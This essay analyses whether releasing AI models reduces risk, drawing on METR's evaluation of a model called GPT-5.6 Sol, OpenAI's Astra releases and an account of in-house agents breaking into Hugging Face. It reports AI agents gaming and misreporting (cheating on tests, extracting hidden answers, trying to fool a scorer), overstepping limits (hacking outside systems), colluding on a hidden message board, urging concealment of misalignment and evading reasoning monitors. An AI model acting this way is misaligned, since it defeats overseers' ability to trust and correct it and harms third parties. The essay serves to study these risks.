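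Reward hacking did appear in METR's (2026) tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. METR grew out of the evaluation team that had asked Christiano to write his post. It gives agents software tasks and works out a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes half the time. In METR's standard scaffold, Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model so far. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

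The cheating was so common that METR considers none of its estimates of Sol's time horizon robust. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges cheating by the model.

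This is evidence against the claim that stating a goal in plain English eliminates reward misspecification. Sol's tasks came with written instructions, and METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows. Extracting the answer is the same kind of trick as the Lego one, but Sol could read its instructions. METR did not establish that reinforcement learning was the cause, and it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Christiano's prediction about the order of events is harder to judge. An agent that can do half of all 11-hour programming tasks honestly is already very useful, so usefulness may have come first. But he expected little reward hacking because he thought nobody would need to train agents on measurable goals, and developers have done so anyway.

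This evidence gives the GPT-10 argument mixed support. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model inside an agent would not know what its outputs were for. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation itself, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. But people discovered those attempts, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, and credits OpenAI with monitoring its agents extensively and not training against their written reasoning. Such training would have given the model a reason to disguise that reasoning. METR's confidentiality agreement let OpenAI review its text, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

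OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in 2025 that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

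Astra's architecture may be part of the reason its reasoning is less legible. An ordinary language model passes the text through its layers once for each word or piece of a word it produces, so it has to write out a long chain of reasoning. Astra's looped design can run the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the reasoning can go unwritten. Forkast, a trade publication, blames this design for the loss of legibility. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more worried that other companies would adopt the method and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

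According to Forkast, Astra also scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of control over its written reasoning, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep things out of it, though Forkast treats the rise as an improvement. OpenAI accepts in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

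That last finding is less reassuring because the reasoning has become harder to read. In June, METR had warned that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra may behave better than Sol, or it may be better at avoiding detection, and it is harder to tell which when people can read less of its reasoning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that Sol and Astra are not the agents they recommended, since they proposed to leave the underlying model roughly as it was and improve the parts around it. This is a fair defence of the design, but it does not support the forecast, on which the risk estimate depends. If q is 50 per cent, the total risk cannot fall below about 5 per cent on Carlsmith's figures, however safe the readable agents are. Goldstein has since expressed broader doubts. Cappelen, Goldstein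 and Hawthorne raise a series of challenges to the viability of alignment, one of which is that AIs will form goals that conflict with those of humans.

### Easier control for the wrong people

A design that makes agents do what their users want also does so for malicious users. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) grants for the sake of argument that language agents are easier to align, but objects that if people can easily give an AI any goal in plain English, they can easily give it a destructive one. More people will then try, including people who could not have programmed such a system themselves.

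Yum thinks even readability can help an attacker. An organisation that wants to use AI to develop a biological weapon might hesitate because the system could make a disastrous error. If its members can read the agent's plans, or merely believe they can, they may feel safe enough to go ahead. Yum does not trust a model's refusals to prevent this, because users have repeatedly found ways around them. He also does not expect developers to manage to limit access to responsible users, since hackers steal software, insiders already have it, and malicious applicants can pretend to be trustworthy during screening.

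He also claims that language agents would probably do more harm than good, though he says this claim is more speculative. He compares possible benefits, such as better cancer detection, with possible harms, such as surveillance and engineered pathogens. He argues that the harms outweigh the benefits because some are irreversible, because criminals do not wait for regulators, and because causing damage is easier than sustaining a benefit. He adds that misaligned AI has often been harmless or even funny, as when translation software garbles a name, whereas an AI that faithfully serves a malicious user is almost always dangerous. Even so, he thinks it would be rash to conclude that nobody should use language agents.

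Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that reducing one risk may increase the other, but he objects to how Yum weighs benefits against harms. He counts only the differences from a world where AI research proceeds at its normal rate without the alignment strategy. Cancer detection and surveillance depend on advances in computer vision and language models that will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so most of the benefits and harms Yum lists drop out of the comparison. He also points out that Yum's list of harms includes biological weapons but omits a misalignment catastrophe, which language agents are supposed to prevent. People who worry about misalignment have in mind systems that are competent at something nobody intended, rather than systems that make funny mistakes.

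For existential risk alone, the comparison comes to this:

*net change = change in P(misalignment catastrophe) + change in P(malicious-actor catastrophe)*

Under the modest revision, the first term is about −8 percentage points, so language agents would do net harm only if they raised the probability of a malicious-actor catastrophe by more than 8 points. Yum gives no reason to expect an increase that large. But the −8 depends on Carlsmith's starting figure of 10 per cent. Someone who put the original risk of misalignment at 0.5 per cent and accepted the same proportional reduction would get only −0.4 points, which a small rise in the risk from deliberate misuse could outweigh. So although Kirk-Giannini's method is right, Yum's conclusion could still be correct if misalignment was never very likely.

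### From a design to a release

None of these authors argues that releasing a model makes humanity safer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend that people who invest in agents choose language agents over other kinds, though they grant that building no agents might be safer still. Christiano defends publishing information about what agents can do, partly because he fears that people might later suddenly exploit abilities that had gone unused. Yum discusses restricted access only to say that it would fail. A company could accept everything Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say about the design of language agents, build readable agents for its own staff, and never give the public access to them.

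The argument supports release only if releasing a model, compared with keeping it in-house, makes it more likely that the most powerful AI systems will be readable agents (that is, if release raises q). This may be true, because most outsiders cannot afford to train a leading model and so have to get more out of an existing one by writing better scaffolds, and customers who prefer products they can understand may reward developers for keeping the steps readable. But customers also pay for results, and their money can fund the reinforcement learning that makes the steps less readable. Even if release does raise q, the benefit may be small. If q rose from 50 to 55 per cent, and readable agents carried no risk at all, Carlsmith's 10 per cent would imply a reduction in risk of half a percentage point.

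Somebody also has to read what the agent writes. OpenAI monitored internal use and found incidents that it could investigate and share with METR. An outsider who runs an agent in AutoGPT's continuous mode may never open the log. Even one who does can see less than METR could, because OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning for the evaluation but has usually shown customers at most a summary. Users of a model with open weights can read everything it writes, but they can also retrain it without trying to keep its reasoning readable.

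## The case that release gives society warning and time to prepare

Anyone can see what released agents do. Supporters of release argue that governments, companies and researchers can therefore learn about the risks while AI is still weak, and have time to prepare for stronger systems. The argument fails if people ignore the warnings, or if release speeds up AI so much that society ends up with less time to prepare.

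### Half a day back for every day spent

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, by Christiano, argues that improving agents early speeds up AI progress at first but slows it later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on the agents built from them, Christiano reasoned, a small extra investment could make AI much more capable almost at once. He called this unused potential in existing models an "overhang". Once agents became profitable, companies would invest much more in them and quickly use up the easy improvements. If people made some of those improvements earlier, fewer would remain for that rush.

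Suppose that better agents speed up AI by one day today and give back *r* days later, and that a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now. Measured in days at today's value:

*net gain = r × v − 1*

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and v about 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The half day regained is worth as much as the whole day lost. He was sympathetic to any r from 0 to 0.9, and thought v could be much higher than 2.

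| Days returned (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At v = 2, his range for r runs from the loss of a whole day to a gain of 0.8 days.

Christiano values later days more because he expects that once AI systems become dangerous, far more people will work on the risks, and they will be able to study systems much closer to the ones that worry them. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. That would favour the right-hand column if people do use the later days.

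The value of r, the number of days regained later for each day lost now, depends on how neglected the work is. If every kind of AI progress speeds up by a day, everything happens a day sooner and no time is regained, so Christiano put the average r at zero. Agents were an exception because so little money had gone into them. Developers have since begun to train their leading models on long tasks with tools, so that neglect has largely ended and r has probably fallen. At r = 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five times as much as a day now to break even.

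### What release adds to information

Christiano was more confident about sharing information, by which he meant test results, accounts of what agents do well and badly, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He thought a realistic increase in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it caused. The people pushing AI forward already know what their models can do, so the information is mostly new to officials and scientists elsewhere.

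He was writing about information and agent design, and did not discuss whether developers should release their models. A company can publish a model's test results without releasing the model. His ratio therefore doesn't automatically apply to release, which has more downsides because it also creates products and customers and gives rivals something to copy.

Suppose that publishing test results adds 1 unit of risk through acceleration and removes 7. Releasing the model as well might remove another 2 units, because outsiders discover things the tests missed, but add 4 through further acceleration. Publication and release together would remove more risk than they add (9 units against 5), but publication alone would do better (7 against 1). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an argument for openness about AI may not justify releasing the model.

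Release may nevertheless teach people things that a company's report would leave out. Christiano recalls that within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, several outsiders independently discovered chain of thought, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. People inside OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained the model. In his account, it didn't spread more widely partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it did not yet work very well. Release therefore taught some outsiders a basic idea that insiders already had, and wider access might have taught it to more of them sooner.

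### Gradual deployment

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing successively stronger systems, because a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. Each release would let people experience a slightly stronger system, discover its faults, and write rules for it while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI would use what it learned to make the next system safer. The paper argued that planning without this experience would not work because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems first would minimise "one shot to get it right" situations.

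Frequent release could let society adapt to new abilities in smaller steps. If an ability doubles every four months and the public gets a new model every two months, each model is about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If the developer instead waits two years, the next model is 64 times as capable. A law or security system that can cope with a 1.4-fold increase may be useless against a 64-fold one.

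OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* restated this position in 2025 and tied it to a change in how the company expected AGI to arrive. OpenAI had once expected a single leap, which was part of why it withheld its model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It argued that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also accepted that some models might be too dangerous for general release. It could restrict these to trusted users, or keep them internal and release only tools that the models had developed.

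Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the new wording subtly favoured release unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be an odd standard for a policy meant to produce evidence, because if a model must be released before anyone can learn how dangerous it is, nobody will have such evidence in time to stop the release.

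How well gradual deployment prepares society also depends on whether the dangerous step is similar to the steps before it. An AI that does most of the research for its successor might improve very quickly inside a company, between two public releases. The public would then have learned little from chatbots about the dangerous system. Researchers can also learn about a model before any customer uses it, by studying its internal workings or testing it in a closed environment.

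In late 2026 OpenAI still releases models often, but it limits who gets access first and to which abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and that only a group of testers would initially have the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got Astra first, with paying users and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and the first to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability.

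OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the model's performance at "staying within scope and authorization". The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's list of releases shows several smaller models in September and October, one advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI explained that it now requires stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, which slows releases.

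OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, is a good example of preparation before wide release. OpenAI gave the model to a few vetted customers on 5 November. By then, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had begun to publish fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed patches. This work made software used by millions of people safer. But OpenAI's own staff found the flaws, so this preparation did not require public release.

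In September 2026, after more than three years of gradual deployment, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of a concern that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. The chief scientist added that the company could hold back further scaling on its own, but that broader interventions were required. Perhaps people would have been even less prepared without ChatGPT and its successors. Still, if release mainly works by giving society time to prepare, it is discouraging that one of the people in charge of it thinks society is still unprepared.

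### A small disaster first

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, assumes that governments will not prepare but thinks warnings can still work. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argues that governments react after a first small disaster, often too strongly, and that they will do so soon enough to deal with criminals who misuse open models. His examples of this pattern are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19, and the break-in at Hugging Face.

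The month before, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed a letter supporting open weights. Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last. He thinks that people who fear a superintelligent takeover would use up all their political influence if they campaigned for a ban, and would lose anyway. He advises them to campaign for action in advance only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

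He thinks hacking fails that test. He expects criminals to use open models to break into computers and do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks that either defenders will cope or the government will ban the models before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. A campaign of anthrax letters would then kill two people instead of one, and he expects that to be enough to make the government panic.

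The objection he considers strongest is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly. There may be no attempt at all while AI is going from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. How likely is such a gap? If attempts occur independently at an average of *λ* a year, and that stage of progress takes *T* years, then:

*P(no attempt in that time) = e^(−λT)*

Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings. The rates in this table are invented:

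| | One attempt every five years | One attempt a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness doubles every four months (T = 3 years) | 55% | 5% |
| Effectiveness doubles every month (T = 9 months) | 86% | 47% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI raised the rate from one attempt every five years to one a year, the chance of getting no warning would fall from 55 to 5 per cent with slower progress, but only from 86 to 47 per cent with faster progress. He also argues that hacking alone would get people's attention, even if bioterrorists did nothing. That is plausible, but a government alarmed by hacking might improve computer security and do nothing about the biological abilities of open models.

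A thousandfold improvement would also leave an attacker far from causing extinction. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person would kill a thousand, a horrifying crime that would warn society of the danger. But the harm from contagious diseases does not grow smoothly with an attacker's skill. If each infected person passes a disease to 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case ends after about ten. If the figure is 1.5 and nobody intervenes, the disease can infect more than half of a population with no immunity. A modest improvement in an attacker's skill could make the difference between these two outbreaks, with no medium-sized disaster in between to warn society.

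Even if the warning leads to a ban, the ban cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. So Alexander's argument works only if the warning arrives, and the government acts, before anyone publishes a model dangerous enough to matter.

None of this reassures him about misalignment, because he thinks a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before it attacked Pearl Harbor, and would be less likely than Japan to miscalculate. No small disaster would come first, and finding a way to align such a system could take years, so he wants people to save their influence for the danger of takeover. He takes some comfort from the lead of closed models over open ones, which he puts at about six months. If the closed models were aligned, they could help people use those months to prepare for open models that were not.

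Alexander's distinction is mostly right, but less advanced systems can still give warning of misalignment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were too clumsy to avoid discovery. Such incidents give warning only until models learn to avoid detection, as METR feared they might. After that, neither public release nor in-house testing would reveal much misalignment in advance.

### Does release speed up the race?

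In a 2023 statement, OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" as something that might make it change its deployment plans. Release could accelerate such a race by bringing in money, provoking rivals, and giving them something to copy.

Bloomberg's account of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the first two effects. OpenAI announced that the model had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The announcement came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Companies that raced in secret would have less to sell and fewer results to show investors.

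Income from customers undermines the overhang argument for release. Christiano's favourable value of r applied to agents because they were neglected, whereas this income pays for chips, larger models, research and agents. When everything speeds up together, the average r is zero, and each day of acceleration loses one day. He argues that buying existing chips early slows progress later, because the next advance has to wait for new chips and eventually for new factories, but he puts r well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power. If customers' money pays for more chip factories and r is −0.5, a day of acceleration loses the equivalent of two days at v = 2.

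Christiano himself doubted that extra excitement would speed things up much. The people who most wanted progress were already short of chips and trained scientists, so doubling their enthusiasm would not double their speed. He also complained that when people blame acceleration on training newcomers, publishing ideas and publicising products, the shares they assign to these causes often add up to more than 100 per cent. These points suggest that a single release has a small effect, but they are less persuasive about the practice of release as a whole, which has given the leading companies their customers.

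Imitation is harder to assess. OpenAI told CNA that it was seeing more attempts to imitate its models through distillation. A leading developer that thinks imitators are close behind may hurry or take less care. Alexander says that the best open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed models for several years. That steady gap could mean either that imitation has not been enough to close it or that the leaders have sped up to preserve it.

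Release can also slow a company down, because customers dislike agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its authority, and spent nearly two months on a replacement. A developer that didn't sell its models would have had no launch to postpone. But staff can still use a model after its launch is postponed, so the commercial incentive is weakest for the most capable systems, which developers have in-house before they sell them.

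### How governments and companies responded in 2026

The second half of 2026 was a fair test of whether warnings change policy. In June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine leading models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets this as a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. If so, knowledge of what models could do changed policy a little without a disaster, as Christiano would have predicted.

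The companies were the first to react to the July break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By November, as Bloomberg noted, both companies had said publicly that pacing development would make sense, and both were still releasing models.

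The government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that verifies them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had "apparently" gone in the opposite direction from its June order. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

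Further steps followed slowly. On 4 October, Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned studies of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for an internal team and an outside auditor, both due by the end of the year, and for minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

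Some officials already have the power to act. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

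The warnings influenced policy, but by early December they had produced no new federal law, and the main commitments were still promises. This response was much milder than the panic Alexander expects. He could still be right, since nobody died at Hugging Face and he was predicting the response to crimes committed with open models. But the episode gives reason to doubt that a small disaster would produce a ban, because agents from a leading company hacked another company and the White House responded with a voluntary accord.

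These events are also weak evidence that the warning comes from release. The break-in came from agents under test inside OpenAI, and much of the later response was aimed at that kind of failure. The accord, for example, calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, customers using the same models with those safeguards would not have seen this failure, because the safeguards that make a release acceptable can also hide what a model would do without them.

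A defender of release could answer that officials and voters took the news seriously because they had used AI agents themselves. This may well be true, but nobody seems to have measured it. Release also lets many people see the evidence, whereas a failure inside a company may never become public unless the company reports it.

Outside assessors could fill part of that gap. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models and will publish two reports. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the scheme but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including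 evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI keeps to that condition, the public could learn that a model is dangerous before its release.

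## The case that models kept in-house are the greater danger

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a company can put the public at risk merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. In it, METR criticises AI companies and evaluators, itself included, for concentrating on tests just before release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

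METR describes three dangers. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these during months of internal use. Theft is especially hard to rule out, because a company can end outsiders' use of a hosted model by closing the interface, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

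Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the companies developing the most advanced systems will be the first to use them. Inside the company, a model may have fewer safeguards than a product for customers, because filters get in the way of researchers testing everything it can do. It may also have wider access, because an agent that works on the company's code needs access to it, and it may help to build its successor, because a company with an AI that can do research will want to use it for AI research. As a result, the strongest model may have the fewest restraints where it could do the most damage. If it had a hidden goal, it might even pass that goal on by influencing the code and data that shape the next model.

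METR did not claim that in-house use is more dangerous than release. It accepted that testing before release prevents many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime, and is probably necessary. It wanted companies to test models before their staff used them widely, to monitor internal use, to secure the weights, and to tell the public how they manage these risks.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

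Daniel Kokotajlo makes a bolder argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the end of the decade.

Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to keep it secret for some months. He guessed in 2025 that companies typically took three to nine months to announce a new frontier ability. With AGI the delay could be longer, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know. The company's leaders would fear that the public would object, that rivals would speed up, and that the government might stop them. Kokotajlo compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their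 funding.

If the AI were kept in-house, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved. If the company hid the project from the president, a whistleblower might persuade him to shut it down. A president who already knew about it would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor, and he would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them might leak.

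Kokotajlo fears that this group would approve a system that only seemed aligned. Engineers can fix faults they can see, but some faults would lead the system to hide them or resist correction. One such fault could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than people and has wide permissions. He expects hurried development, with AI doing much of the work, to produce at least a few such faults. He points out that SpaceX's rockets still blow up, even though the company understands them far better than anyone understands a neural network. SpaceX can then fix the problem and try again, which may be impossible with an AI that resists correction.

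He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI whose makers believe it is aligned. He reluctantly offers odds, but they are hard to use because he gives seven figures for six outcomes, and the figures add up to 95 per cent.

Part of the argument is that openness would let more people look for faults. Kokotajlo thinks it would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the task. The same calculation that made a large number of users look dangerous supports wider access here. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a given fault, 30 insiders have a 3 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 3,000 people have a 95 per cent chance. The advantage is much smaller if insiders are good at the job, since 30 people with a one-in-ten chance each would find the fault 96 per cent of the time. If the AI hides the fault from every available method, extra reviewers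 don't help.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would intensify a race that somebody reckless might win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would discover a secret project even if the American public did not, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Kokotajlo wants companies to report what their best internal models can do, publish their reasons for thinking the models safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. These measures stop well short of open weights, and a company could adopt them all without selling the model to the general public, so his essay is a case against secrecy and only partly a case for release. He says he is not confident in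 the argument, and is even less confident in particular policies.

### Power in a few hands

Secrecy could also be disastrous if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted. They could instruct it to help them take over the US government and later the world. Kokotajlo also describes a less dramatic temptation. After making reckless decisions, they might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and might ask the AI how to avoid that. He once thought the solution was to make sure good people got to AGI first, but he now expects that even they would be tempted.

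A takeover by the people in charge of an in-house model would count as a malicious-actor catastrophe if nobody could ever reverse it. Keeping a model in-house is usually meant to keep it away from malicious actors, but it offers no protection when those actors are the people in charge.

How much power a secret gives them depends on how fast AI is improving. This table shows how far a company's internal model would be ahead of what the public knows about, at two invented rates of progress and at both ends of Kokotajlo's range for the delay:

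| | Three months' delay | Nine months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every four months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Ability doubles every month | 8 times | 512 times |

If AI research becomes largely automated, a delay before release that is tolerable now could give the few people with access to a model an enormous advantage. Regular releases would reduce that advantage only if they came soon after the company developed the capabilities being released.

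One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that openness would spread power, arguing that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI holds all the power, even if they choose generously. The commenter predicts that if the developers told the president, he would take control. If they tried to let the public decide, the government would subvert the process, or the result would be more or less random because nobody knows how to combine the preferences of all humanity. This is a strong objection to the idea that openness would produce a fair outcome. Kokotajlo makes the weaker claim that a small group is less likely to seize power if everyone else knows what is happening. That is plausible while the group still depends on others for money, electricity and legal protection. For this purpose, a public list of what the company's internal models can do might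 be more useful than access to a year-old chatbot.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, in-house agents broke out while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model for internal use only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part. Both ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to the versions it offers customers.

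METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used a hidden message board to help each other cheat in the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

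The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

The agents did all this in pursuit of a very narrow goal. The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to cheat on any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject a correct answer if they had cheated to get it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer, but the attack did not improve their scores. Several agents declined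 to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Others noted that it was probably unauthorised but carried on.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
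| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage; its repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
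| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility |

OpenAI said in a talk at a security conference that it discovered it was responsible when it asked to have some credentials revoked and learned that they already had been (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. The company says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. If people inside one company failed to pass on such a warning, Kokotajlo's worry about a few dozen overseers is plausible.

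The case also fits Apollo's description of in-house use. OpenAI had switched off customer safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It later found that the scaffold and instructions used in ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI already had a system that monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

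OpenAI was fairly open once it understood what had happened. It announced within a day that it was responsible, let outsiders read the agents' raw reasoning, and published a technical report. But the public learned of the main model's existence only because its agents had attacked another company.

### From a break-in to a takeover

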